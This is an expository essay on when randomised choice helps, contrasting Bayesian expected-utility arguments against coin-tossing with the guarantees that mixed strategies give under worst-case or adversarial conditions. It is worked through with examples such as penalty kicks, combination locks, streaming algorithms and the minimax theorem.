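# Randomised choice under worst-case pressure and the Bayesian case against it

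## The question and the terms it needs

Randomised choice means using a chance device, such as a coin, to choose among several acts. A goalkeeper facing a penalty kick in football has reason to use one. The keeper has to commit to a side at about the moment the kicker does. If the kicker went right the last three times, the keeper may expect right again, but the kicker may guess this and go left, and the keeper may anticipate that too. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, uses the case to show how a player's own reasoning can undermine every prediction it produces. The keeper can end this regress by tossing a coin, because the kicker cannot predict how it will land.

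Real penalties put numbers on this. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 kicks from professional matches, and Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of slides for their game theory course, reduce the record to two sides. Out of every 100 kicks, this many did not end in a goal:

| | Kicker goes left | Kicker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper dives left | 42 | 7 |
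| Keeper dives right | 5 | 30 |

A keeper who always dives left will face kickers who go right, and will save 7 penalties in 100. Always diving right is slightly worse, at 5. A keeper who tosses a fair coin saves 23.5 if the kicker goes left and 18.5 if the kicker goes right, so tossing a coin saves at least 18.5 on average. Suppose the keeper has studied this kicker and puts the chance of a kick to the left at 60%. Diving left then saves 28 in 100 on average, while the coin, which ignores what the keeper has learned, saves only 21.5.

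According to Bayesian decision theory, an agent that assigns a probability to every possible state of the world never gains by choosing at random. But game theorists and computer scientists prove guarantees that only a random choice can give. Both results are theorems, so the conflict between them must come from their assumptions. The conflict also arises well outside football. Experimenters assign patients to treatments at random and engineers add noise to learning programs, and Icard notes that Bayesians have objected to the arguments for both.

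### Acts, states and payoffs

In a decision problem, an agent picks one of several *acts* without knowing which of several *states* the world is in. The keeper's acts are the two dives, and the states are the kicker's two choices. The act and the state together determine an outcome, and *utility* is a number that measures how good that outcome is for the agent. A payoff table lists these utilities.

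A *prior* is the probability distribution an agent holds over the states before it acts. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its state. In symbols, with p(s) for the probability of state s and U(a, s) for the payoff of act a in that state,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) U(a, s), summed over all states s.

The keeper's 28 above is 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 7.

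A *pure act* is one the agent chooses without a random draw. A *mixed act* is a choice the agent makes by drawing one of several acts with fixed probabilities. Its payoff in a given state of the world is the average of those acts' payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the draw. This average is different from an average over states, because the agent sets the probabilities of the draw, while the probabilities of the states are a matter of belief.

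A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do, or the probability of each option, in every situation that may arise. "Dive left against left-footed kickers and toss a coin against everyone else" is a policy. A policy is equivalent to a mixed act when there is a single decision and nothing to observe first, but the two differ when the agent makes a sequence of decisions or forgets.

*Maximin* ranks choices by their worst expected payoff over all states. The expectation is taken only over the agent's random draws, and the states are given no probabilities. The keeper's two pure acts score 7 and 5 by this criterion, and the fair coin scores 18.5. Maximin appeals to someone with no prior worth trusting, but its drawback is that a disastrous state counts in full however unlikely it is.

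A table with rounder numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 3 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 1 |

An agent that knew the state would take A in state 1 and B in state 2. Without that knowledge, neither act is safe, because each yields nothing in one of the states, and A's larger prize alone does not determine the choice. The right choice depends on whether the agent has a prior and on the criterion it applies.

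*Regret* is how much worse a method did than the best fixed alternative would have done in hindsight. Suppose the agent faces the choice in the same table ten times, and state 1 occurs four times and state 2 six times. Always taking A would have earned 12, and always taking B would have earned 6, so a method that earned 9 has a regret of 3. The benchmark is the best single act repeated every time. It is far less demanding than perfect foresight, which would have earned 18. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, measure prediction methods this way. They take the expected number of mistakes a method makes on a sequence and subtract the number its best adviser makes on that sequence, without assuming anything about how the sequence arose.

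### Three environments

Whether the keeper should want a coin depends on what the kicker can find out. Three cases cover most of the argument.

An *indifferent environment* does not respond to the agent at all. The kicker in this case has habits but no knowledge of the keeper. An *adversary* knows the agent's method and picks the state that hurts it most, but it cannot see the agent's *private random bits*, the outcomes of its random draws, before it moves. This kicker knows that the keeper will toss a coin and does not know how the coin will land. An *all-seeing adversary* knows the method and the bits as well. Here is how the keeper fares in each case, again in kicks kept out per 100:

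| | Always dive left | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent kicker, who goes left 60% of the time | 28 | 21.5 |
| Adversary | 7 | 18.5 |
| All-seeing adversary | 7 | 6 |

Flipping a coin helps the keeper only in the middle row. If the kicker sees how the coin landed, flipping it is slightly worse than always diving left, because half the time the keeper dives to the side with the lower worst-case chance of a save.

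The two adversaries differ in the order of averaging over the draw and minimising over the state. Let u(r, s) be the payoff when the draw is r and the state is s. Against the adversary, the agent gets the minimum over s of the average over r, because the state is fixed before the draw. Against the all-seeing adversary, the agent gets the average over r of the minimum over s, because each draw meets the state that is worst for it. This change of order lowers the keeper's payoff from 18.5 to 6.

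Saying that an environment "knows" the agent's bits is shorthand for saying that the state can depend on them. No mind has to be involved. A standard algorithm, described in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026), shows why this dependence matters. It estimates the sum of the squares of a long list of numbers without storing the list. The program gives each position a random sign, plus or minus, keeps only the running total of the signed numbers, and squares that total at the end. For the list (1, 1), the true answer is 2. The signed total is 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal chance, so its square is 4, 0, 0 or 4, which averages 2. The average is correct for any list chosen independently of the signs, even by an enemy who knows the whole program. If the choice depends on the signs, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if a list has a hundred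 entries, each 1 or −1 to match the sign at its position, the true answer is 100, but the signed total is also 100, so the program outputs 10,000.

Such a leak can happen without malice. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of a network monitor that reroutes traffic whenever its estimate looks suspicious. The estimate depends on the random signs and affects later traffic, so the input gradually becomes dependent on the random bits.

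When decisions come in sequence, it matters when the opponent sees the random bits. An online algorithm must answer each request before seeing the next, and its opponent always has a description of the method. Albers, in *Online algorithms*, says the crucial question is whether the opponent may also see the outcomes of earlier draws. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) classified the possibilities. Its *oblivious* adversary must fix all its requests in advance, and randomising can help a great deal against it. For example, a computer with room for K pages in its fast memory must fetch a page whenever a program asks for one it does not hold. No deterministic rule for discarding pages can guarantee fewer than about K times as many fetches as the best schedule in hindsight. A randomised rule can reduce that factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K,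 which for a hundred pages is about 5.2 instead of 100.

An *adaptive* adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to the previous ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomising adds no power against the strongest form of this adversary, where the benchmark is again the best schedule in hindsight. If some randomised method achieves a guarantee, so does some deterministic one. The proof treats a randomised method as a lottery over deterministic methods. An adversary that could defeat every deterministic method would also defeat the lottery. So if no adversary can defeat the lottery, none can defeat every deterministic method, and at every request there is at least one answer that does not let the adversary force a win. Always giving such an answer is a deterministic method. The adversary never sees a draw before the agent makes it, but it can wait for an answer and then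 send requests for which that answer was a bad choice.

Other cases fall between these. In *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022), the adversary sees the program's whole memory and every random bit it has used so far, but the program draws fresh bits after each of the adversary's moves.

Much of the dispute is about which of these environments "worst case" refers to. In the usual analysis of randomised algorithms, it refers to the adversary, who chooses the worst input, while performance is averaged over the algorithm's own random draws. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), thinks this usage is misleading. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes making two copies of a random string and giving one to the algorithm and the other to the opponent. The algorithm makes the same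 predictions it would have made anyway, but the proof of its better guarantee no longer holds. This is correct, and it moves the analysis from the second row of the table to the third. Whether the third row is the one to worry about is an empirical question that can't be settled by a proof.

The Bayesian theorem assumes, as Icard makes explicit, that the state of the environment does not depend causally on which mixed act the agent selects. This assumption fails when an opponent at rock-paper-scissors will learn the agent's probabilities before moving. The even mixture is then plainly best, and Icard sets the case aside as trivial. He leaves room for a subtler case, in which the opponent predicts well without observing anything, so the agent's leaning towards rock is evidence that the opponent will play paper.

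### Random, pseudorandom, unpredictable

A coin toss has several properties that can occur separately. Icard's list includes unpredictability, independence from the state of the world, and long-run frequencies that converge as probability theory requires. Different uses need different properties. A medical trial needs an assignment unconnected with the patients' traits, but it does not matter whether somebody could have predicted it from, say, the second hand of a clock. A goalkeeper facing a penalty needs unpredictability, because a kicker who knows which way the goalkeeper will dive can shoot the other way.

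A source has *true randomness* if nothing that exists beforehand fixes its outcome. The usual example is a quantum measurement. A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a longer sequence that looks random to its users. Anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce the sequence exactly. For many purposes this is no drawback. Woodruff and Zhou point out that the random signs in the list-summing program can come from a short seed, since the proof only requires any four of them to be independent of one another.

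*Unpredictability* is a relation between a sequence and a particular observer. Yudkowsky points out that against an opponent who has read the agent's source code, the same moves 1, 2, 1, 3 are good if they come from a quantum device and bad if they come from a deterministic rule. His copied string is as random in origin as anything can be, but it is useless against anyone who holds the copy. A deterministic rule can serve perfectly well against an opponent who cannot work it out.

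A sequence can pass statistical tests and still be predictable to an opponent. The pattern LLLRLRRR, repeated for ever, contains each of the eight possible runs of three equally often, as a fair coin would in the long run, but a child could learn to continue it. Generators in everyday use are much harder to predict, but a commenter under Yudkowsky's post warns that a common one, the Mersenne Twister, works well in simulations but is not secure against an adversary. Cryptographers want sequences that no feasible computation can predict, and Icard notes that whether deterministic programs can produce them depends on unproved conjectures.

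### Origins of the dispute

The mathematician Émile Borel wrote on games that mix chance and skill in the early 1920s, and in 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the basic result on the value of mixed acts in two-player games of pure conflict. Abraham Wald brought the worst-case criterion into statistics in the 1940s by treating inference as a game against nature. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) provided axioms for the Bayesian side. Savage still saw some need for randomising, which he traced, in a line that Icard quotes, to "the imperfection of actual people". In November 2008 Yudkowsky attacked the use of randomising in machine learning on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, defended it in the comments. Writers on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, resumed the argument in 2014.

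## Why an expected-utility maximiser gains nothing from a coin

In the earlier table, act A pays 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while act B pays nothing in state 1 and 1 in state 2. An agent with a prior of 1/2 on each state expects 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it expects half of 1.5 plus half of 0.5, which is 1.0. A biased coin changes the weights, but the result always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so no coin does better than choosing A.

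### The proof

Write δ(a) for the probability with which a mixed act δ selects the pure act a. The expected utility of δ is

EU(δ) = Σ p(s) [Σ δ(a) U(a, s)],

where the inner sum averages over the agent's draw and the outer sum over the states. The total stays the same if the agent averages over the states first:

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) [Σ p(s) U(a, s)] = Σ δ(a) EU(a).

The expected utility of a mixed act is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the pure acts in it. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one of those pure acts does at least as well as the mixture. The proof works because taking two averages in either order gives the same result. The order can matter when one of them is a minimum instead, which is why reversing it took the goalkeeper from 18.5 saves to 6.

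A coin is harmless only when the two acts have equal expected utility. If state 1 has probability p, act A is worth 3p and act B is worth 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/4, where both acts and every mixture of them are worth 0.75. At any other prior, a mixture is worth less than the better act, and a fair coin loses half the difference between the two.

Expected-utility theory gives people no special reason to break ties with a coin, though they often do. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that the coin adds options, since someone who is indifferent between two acts is also indifferent among infinitely many biased coins and still has to pick one. Zollman also describes a preference for a coin as a preference for ignorance, because an agent about to toss a coin doesn't know what it will do, as it would if it had picked a pure act. An expected-utility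 maximiser never strictly prefers to avoid free information, so it has no reason to remain ignorant of its own act.

The theorem also applies to games, provided the player has probabilities for the opponent's moves. Icard illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the player puts the chance of the opponent playing rock at 34% and the other two moves at 33% each. Playing paper is then worth 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01, while the even mixture is worth 0, so a Bayesian plays paper even though the advantage is tiny. A player who believes the three moves are exactly equally likely may randomise, but would do just as well playing rock every time.

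### Convex value functions

Icard also gives a more general form of the result that does not mention priors. Let V be any function that assigns a value to every choice, pure or mixed. V is *convex* if the value of a mixture never exceeds the corresponding average of the values of its parts:

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂), for every r between 0 and 1.

If V is convex, then for any mixture some pure act is at least as good. Expected utility meets the convexity condition with equality, and some nonlinear criteria also meet it. For instance, an extreme optimist, who ranks choices by their best expected payoff over all states, also gains nothing from a coin. In the small table, A scores 3, B scores 1 and the fair coin scores 1.5, which is below the average of A's and B's scores.

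Anyone who claims a strict benefit from randomising must therefore be using a value function that is not convex. This is a useful test of arguments for randomising, because anyone making such an argument has to say what they are maximising before the test can be applied. Non-convexity is necessary for a benefit but not sufficient, because the value of a mixture can rise above the straight line between the values of two acts while one of the two acts alone still has the highest value.

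### Exploration without a coin

One objection is that a single choice is the wrong test of whether randomising helps. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try options that look inferior, since one of them may turn out to be the best. Icard gives the example of a diner who knows one good dish and wonders about the rest of the menu. Designers of learning programs often get them to try other options by adding randomness to the choice of action.

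Suppose a Bayesian diner knows that a familiar dish is worth 0.6 every time. A new dish is equally likely to be worth 1 every time or 0 every time, and one taste settles which. With one visit left, the diner orders the familiar dish, because 0.6 exceeds the new dish's average of 0.5. With two visits left, ordering the familiar dish twice yields 1.2. Trying the new dish first yields 2 if it is good, and 0 followed by 0.6 if it is bad, for an average of 1.3. The diner should therefore try the new dish first rather than toss a coin, which yields an average of 1.25 even if the diner chooses well on the second visit.

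The proof for single choices extends to sequences of any length. The agent can make all its random draws before the first decision and write them on a list. Given the list, its policy is deterministic, because each history of observations leads to one act. The value of the randomised policy is the average over all possible lists, so some list gives a deterministic policy that does at least as well. Icard notes that the same holds for the agent's thinking. A program that tosses coins while it computes an answer behaves like a lottery over deterministic programs, as long as there are finitely many possible inputs and computation carries no penalty.

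A best deterministic plan exists, but finding it exactly is intractable for sequential problems in general. In one important case, the plan has a simple form. Suppose there are several options, the agent tries one at a time, trying one has no effect on the others, and the agent discounts future payoffs at a constant rate. The optimal policy is then to calculate a number for each option, called its *Gittins index*, and always take the option with the highest. The index is the sure payoff per round that would make the agent indifferent between trying the option and settling for the sure payoff for ever.

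For the new dish, suppose each visit counts 90% as much as the one before. A diner who tries the dish stays with it if it is good, and otherwise gets nothing once and then falls back on the sure payoff x. The index is therefore the solution to x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9x, which is about 0.91. This is far above the dish's average quality of 0.5 because the index includes the value of what the diner may learn. The diner can calculate this bonus for exploring and does not need to toss a coin.

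### What the proof assumes

The argument requires the agent to have a prior, which supplies the weights p(s) for the average. The state must not depend on how the agent selected its act, so that U(a, s) is the same whether a came from reflection or from a die. The agent must also remember what it has seen and done, since otherwise it may lose its place in the list of draws and be unable to follow it.

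The argument also assumes that the agent can think for as long as it needs. The first of Icard's two reasons to randomise applies when it can't. An agent with no time left to think should take the option that looks best so far, which may involve a coin, even if it is quite sure that more thought would lead it to a deterministic choice. Icard calls this principle "banal but unassailable", and he thinks it accounts for much of the intuitive appeal of randomising.

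The last assumption is about preferences and is called the *independence axiom*, one of the standard axioms behind expected utility. It requires that if X is at least as good as Y, then a gamble between X and some third thing Z is at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X. If Z is X itself, the first gamble always yields X, and the second is a toss between X and Y. So the axiom by itself implies that the toss is no better than X. Someone who strictly prefers a toss to both of its possible results violates the axiom.

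### Fairness and the independence axiom

Many people have this preference when they must allocate something indivisible. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the standard example to the economists Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989). In it, a parent with one treat and two children strictly prefers to toss a coin for it. In Zollman's version, a father can attend his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, but not both. If he regards the two as equally good, the axiom implies that a coin toss is exactly as good as either, even though only the toss gives each child an even chance.

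In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, generalised this sort of fairness into a rule he called "geometric rationality". The rule treats an agent as a group of interests, each with its own utilities between 0 and 1. It scores a choice by the geometric mean of the interests' expected utilities, which for two interests is the square root of their product. If attending one child's event is worth 1 to that child and 0 to the other, choosing either event outright scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and a fair coin scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An ordinary average would give all three options 0.5.

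Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who will move to California if Bob gets a job there, which has an 80% chance. They need a fallback, and Bob prefers Boston while Alice prefers Atlanta. Suppose Bob values Atlanta, Boston and California at 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and Alice values them at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Each plan's score is the geometric mean of their expected utilities. If California were impossible, Boston would score 0.35 and Atlanta 0.22. With the 80% chance of California, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.46 and the plan with Boston scores 0.43. The couple chooses Atlanta as the fallback because Bob is already likely to get what he wants. Under the independence axiom, the chance of California could not reverse their ranking of the other two cities.

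A taste for risk can have a similar effect. Zollman works through an example using the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, which lets agents weigh probabilities unevenly. One act yields a utility of −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise. The other yields 10 when the first yields −10, and −2 otherwise. Their expected utilities are 0.8 and −0.8, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the first. Buchak's agent starts from the lowest utility and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the square root, the acts score about 1.38 and 1.79, and a mixture that picks the first with probability 0.517 scores about 2.42.

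Defenders of expected utility usually reply that such examples describe the outcomes too coarsely. "He came to my game after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "he came to my game because he chose me", and the father may value the first more highly. If so, he prefers the toss because it leads to better outcomes, and his preference doesn't violate the axiom. Zollman sees a drawback in this reply, because the new description makes the toss a third act with its own outcomes rather than a mixture of the two original acts. The reply is also too permissive unless something limits what an outcome may include, since a suitable description could make almost any preference consistent with the axiom.

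Once the coin has landed, the father faces a result that he ranks below the toss he has just made, so he seems to have a reason to toss again. The couple has a similar problem. Suppose they pay a penny to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, and then the job falls through. California is no longer an option, and if they judge by the options they have left, they will pay another penny to change back. They end up in Boston, two pennies poorer than if they had never switched. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with arguments of this kind.

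Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the second trade. They made a plan before they knew about the job, Bob had his 80% chance, and they stick to the plan. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the same forum, also denies that agents who drop the axiom are open to exploitation. Gustafsson argues against sticking to a plan in this way. The pump works on agents who decide afresh at every step but not on those who keep to their plans, so the disagreement is about whether a rational agent may keep to a plan that it would not now choose.

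Fairness is the strongest reason an agent with a prior could have for strictly preferring a coin. But fairness has little to do with a goalkeeper choosing which way to dive, or with a program sorting numbers. If coins help in those cases, one of the other assumptions must explain why.

### The combination lock

Engineers nevertheless report that adding randomness improves their programs. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that randomness can improve a method only if some step of the method was doing worse than random.

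His example is a push-button lock with 20 numbers and a combination of four, which makes 20⁴ = 160,000 possibilities. A foolish program enters 0-0-0-0, and if the lock stays shut, enters 0-0-0-0 again. Replacing this with a random combination on each try is a huge improvement. Working through the combinations in order is better still:

| Method | Chance of opening within 80,000 tries | Within 160,000 tries |
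|---|---|---|
| Repeat 0-0-0-0 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Random combination each time | 39% | 63% |
| Every combination in order | 50% | 100% |

The random method wastes tries on combinations that have already failed. It needs 160,000 tries on average, twice as many as the systematic search, and no number of tries guarantees success.

After 0-0-0-0 fails once, the chance that it is correct drops to zero, and the chance of each other combination rises to 1 in 159,999. This matters only because the combination stays the same. If it changed at random every second, all three methods would be equally good. So a programmer who sees that repeating 0-0-0-0 is stupid must already know that the combination is constant, and that knowledge is also enough to rule out repeating any guess. Yudkowsky generalises that if we know enough to see that a deterministic method is unusually stupid, we should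 also be able to find a deterministic method that beats the random one.

He tries the principle on harder cases. Some dial locks open if each number is within 2 of the correct one. Counting upwards one number at a time is now wasteful, because neighbouring tries cover mostly the same combinations, and random guessing will usually do better. Moving in steps of five does better than either, since each try then covers 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 new combinations.

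Another of his examples is closer to real machine learning. A program sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones and should learn to predict blue with 70% probability, but it predicts 90%. Its programmer shuffles in random cards until the prediction drops to 70%, and concludes that learning needs noise. But the program overpredicts blue because it adjusts too much after each card. The noise partly cancels this error, but it also destroys information. If the cards actually came in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the program trained on noisy data might never find it. Smaller adjustments would fix the error and leave the data intact.

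Yudkowsky also observes that when a randomised search performs badly, programmers do not look for a purer source of noise. If the program moves to one of four neighbouring solutions with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 9% and 1%, they adjust the formula that produces these numbers. An ordinary pseudorandom generator works as well as a physical source of randomness. This is good evidence that such searches do not need true randomness, but weaker evidence that they could do without anything resembling it, because programmers choose pseudorandom generators for their resemblance to a series of coin tosses.

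The physicist E. T. Jaynes held much the same view. He titled one section of *Probability Theory* (Jaynes 1995) "The Folly of Randomization", and Icard quotes his maxim that every randomised method has a deterministic rival that "yields better results from the same data" but takes more thinking. This is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that some deterministic method is at least as good under the agent's prior, and does not show how to find it. For example, a searcher who tries all 160,000 combinations in a shuffled order, without repeats, needs about 80,000 tries on average, exactly as many as one who counts upwards.

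Jaynes's mention of extra thinking allows for an exception that Yudkowsky also accepts. Using everything learned from earlier tries can take more work than it saves, and Yudkowsky agrees that programmers are then right to use a quick pseudorandom method. But he attributes the benefit to avoiding a stupid sequence, not to the noise.

His other exception is an intelligent opponent, against whom unpredictability is valuable in itself. An enemy who knows that the searcher will count upwards from 0-0-0-0 can set the lock to the last combination, and the search will take all 160,000 tries. If the searcher shuffles the order in private, the search takes about 80,000 tries on average wherever the enemy sets the lock.

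## Why a worst-case criterion rewards a coin

Trying a lock's combinations in random order helps only against an enemy who would otherwise know the order. Under maximin, which ranks choices by their worst case, that protection counts in favour of randomising.

### Solving the table for its worst case

In the small table, A pays 3 in state 1 only and B pays 1 in state 2 only, so each guarantees 0. If the agent takes A with probability q, it expects 3q in state 1 and 1 − q in state 2. Its guarantee is the smaller of the two:

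| Probability of A | Expected payoff in state 1 | Expected payoff in state 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Raising q helps in state 1 and hurts in state 2, so the guarantee is highest where the two payoffs are equal. That happens when 3q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/4 and a guarantee of 0.75, compared with only 0.5 for a fair coin.

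In each state, the expected payoff plotted against q is a straight line. The minimum of several straight lines is *concave*, so its graph is shaped like a roof and can peak anywhere between the two ends. Expected utility under a prior is a single straight line, which is either highest at one end or level throughout. Maximin passes Icard's test for any claimed benefit from randomising because its value function is not convex.

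Likewise, in the penalty table, a keeper who dives left with probability 5/12 (about 42%) saves an average of 20.4 kicks in 100 whichever way the kicker goes. A keeper who flips a fair coin is guaranteed an average of only 18.5.

These guarantees are averages over the draw. If the small table is in state 1, the agent with q = 1/4 gets nothing three times out of four, when it draws B. Someone who will choose only once and cares about the worst possible outcome gains nothing from the coin, because every option in the table can end in 0.

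### Moving first at no cost

Von Neumann's minimax theorem concerns *zero-sum* games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an opponent picks the state in the small table and wants the agent to get as little as possible. If the agent must commit to a pure act first, the opponent answers A with state 2 and B with state 1, and the agent gets 0. If the opponent must commit to a state first, it picks state 2, and the agent takes B and gets 1. The difference is larger for the goalkeeper, who makes 7 saves when moving first with a pure act and 30 when moving second.

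According to the theorem, the order of moves stops mattering once both sides may mix, as long as each has finitely many options. In symbols,

max over δ of [min over s of Σ δ(a) U(a, s)] = min over p of [max over a of Σ p(s) U(a, s)].

The left side describes a game in which the agent announces a mixed act δ and the opponent replies with the worst state. The right side describes one in which the opponent announces probabilities p for the states and the agent replies with the best act. Both sides equal the *value* of the game, which is 0.75 in the small table and 20.4 in the penalty table. In the penalty table, the kicker's best mixture is to go left about 38% of the time.

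An agent that mixes can therefore move first without losing anything. It can announce that it will take A with probability 1/4, because its expected payoff is then the same in both states. It must still hide the result of the draw, because an opponent who saw it would limit the agent's payoff to 0.

One half of the theorem is easy, since a player never does worse by replying to an announced choice than by announcing first. The other half follows from plotting each option in the small table as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the two states. A is at (3, 0), B is at (0, 1), and the mixtures fill the line between them. No mixture yields more than 0.75 in both states, so this line does not touch the region where both coordinates exceed 0.75. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, and here it is the line through A and B. Along it, 1/4 of the payoff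 in state 1 plus 3/4 of the payoff in state 2 always equals 0.75. These weights are the opponent's best probabilities for the two states. With more states, the same argument works with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Computer scientists use the theorem's equality, which they call Yao's principle, to prove limits on what randomised programs can do.

The theorem does not extend beyond pure conflict. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who could visibly commit first would drive straight, and the other would have to swerve. But if both reason as though they were moving first, they crash.

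### The least favourable prior

Formally, the opponent's probabilities p are a prior over the states, and this is where maximin meets Bayesian decision theory. Here is what an agent expects under several priors, whether or not an opponent exists:

| Prior probability of state 1 | A | B | Maximin mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
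| 3/4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A Bayesian chooses whichever of A and B has the higher expected payoff in each row. That payoff is lowest when the prior is 1/4, which is therefore called the *least favourable prior*. At this prior, the Bayesian's expected payoff equals the payoff that maximin guarantees. The Bayesian may use the maximin mixture, but A or B alone has the same expected payoff.

Under any other prior, choosing the mixture lowers the agent's expected payoff. An agent with a prior of 1/2 gives up half of the 1.5 it expects from A in return for protection against being wrong about the state. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the agent trusts its prior, and neither theorem bears on that.

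A choice is *admissible* if no other choice is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Wald's complete-class theorem implies that, with finitely many acts and states, every admissible choice maximises expected utility under some prior. So a choice made using a worst-case criterion can also be optimal for a Bayesian with a suitable prior.

But the suitable prior comes from the payoffs, not from evidence about the world. Suppose A's payoff in state 1 rises from 3 to 9. The least favourable prior on state 1 falls from 1/4 to 1/10, and so does the maximin agent's probability of taking A. This makes sense against an opponent, who will take more care to avoid state 1 when A's payoff there is higher. If the state is tomorrow's weather, it is perverse to take A less often because its payoff has tripled.

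### Why keep to the probabilities?

Against a kicker who goes left 38% of the time, the keeper saves 20.4 kicks in 100 by diving left, by diving right or by tossing a coin with any bias. The keeper therefore gains nothing against this kicker by diving left 5 times in 12, but that proportion leaves the kicker with no better side. If the keeper dived left half the time, the kicker could gain by always going right. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best reply to the other. The two maximin mixtures form one, but a player who departs from it loses nothing unless the other notices.

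Gibbard calls such a mixture "weakly self-ratifying". A player who knows they are using it has no reason to change, but no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Edward McClennen, a philosopher who wrote *The theory of rationality for ideal games* (1992), accepts the standard solution for zero-sum games but thinks expected-utility reasoning can't support it. In his view, playing against a rational opponent calls for a different kind of rationality from dealing with nature.

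Gibbard replies that the puzzle can arise without an opponent. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in carriers of a certain gene, and the same gene makes its carriers reckless about smoking. Someone who is sure to abstain has evidence that smoking would be safe for them, while someone who is sure to smoke has evidence that it would not be. Smoking and abstaining look equally good at some probability of smoking in between, and that is the only probability at which learning one's own inclination gives no reason to change it. Gibbard concludes that the difficulty comes from choices that are evidence about facts they cannot affect, such as whether the agent carries a gene or what a skilled opponent has predicted.

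The Bayesian statisticians Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, avoid the problem by rejecting special solutions for games. They argue that a player should use whatever they know about the opponent to assign probabilities to the opponent's moves, and then maximise expected utility. On this view, it matters little whether a game is zero-sum, but a great deal whether the players will meet again. The game theorist John Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

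Harsanyi's objection is strongest when a player knows little about an opponent except that the opponent is competent, but even then it doesn't give the player a reason to use a coin. If the keeper infers from the kicker's competence that the kicker will go left 38% of the time, the keeper holds the least favourable prior, and under that prior a coin has no advantage over a pure act.

### Mixtures without coins

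The economist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), which he wrote with Adam Brandenburger, interprets mixtures differently. Each player chooses a definite act, and the mixture describes what the other player believes about that choice. The keeper may have decided to dive left, and the equilibrium probability of 5/12 is how likely the kicker thinks that is.

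On this reading, the probabilities are not a plan that anyone has to keep to. Gibbard favours a similar answer, in which each of two types of opponent always does the same thing, but a player does not know which type they are facing. The difficulty then lies in the players' beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that critics ask how players who choose at the same moment could come to hold correct beliefs about each other.

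Harsanyi had shown how the right frequencies could arise from players who never toss a coin. His *purification* theorem adds a small private disturbance, such as a passing mood, to each player's payoffs. Zollman illustrates it with matching pennies, in which Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the sides match and loses 1 to him if they differ. Each also gets a bonus for showing heads, εx for Ann and εy for Bob, where ε is a small number they both know. Only Ann knows her mood x and only Bob knows his mood y, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2.

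In equilibrium with ε = 0.1, Ann shows heads whenever x exceeds about 0.46 and Bob shows heads whenever y exceeds about 0.53. Each has a single best act in almost every mood, so neither is indifferent. But Bob, who can't see Ann's mood, assigns a 51% chance to her showing heads, and she assigns a 49% chance to his. As ε shrinks towards zero, both figures approach 50%, the equilibrium mixture of the game without moods.

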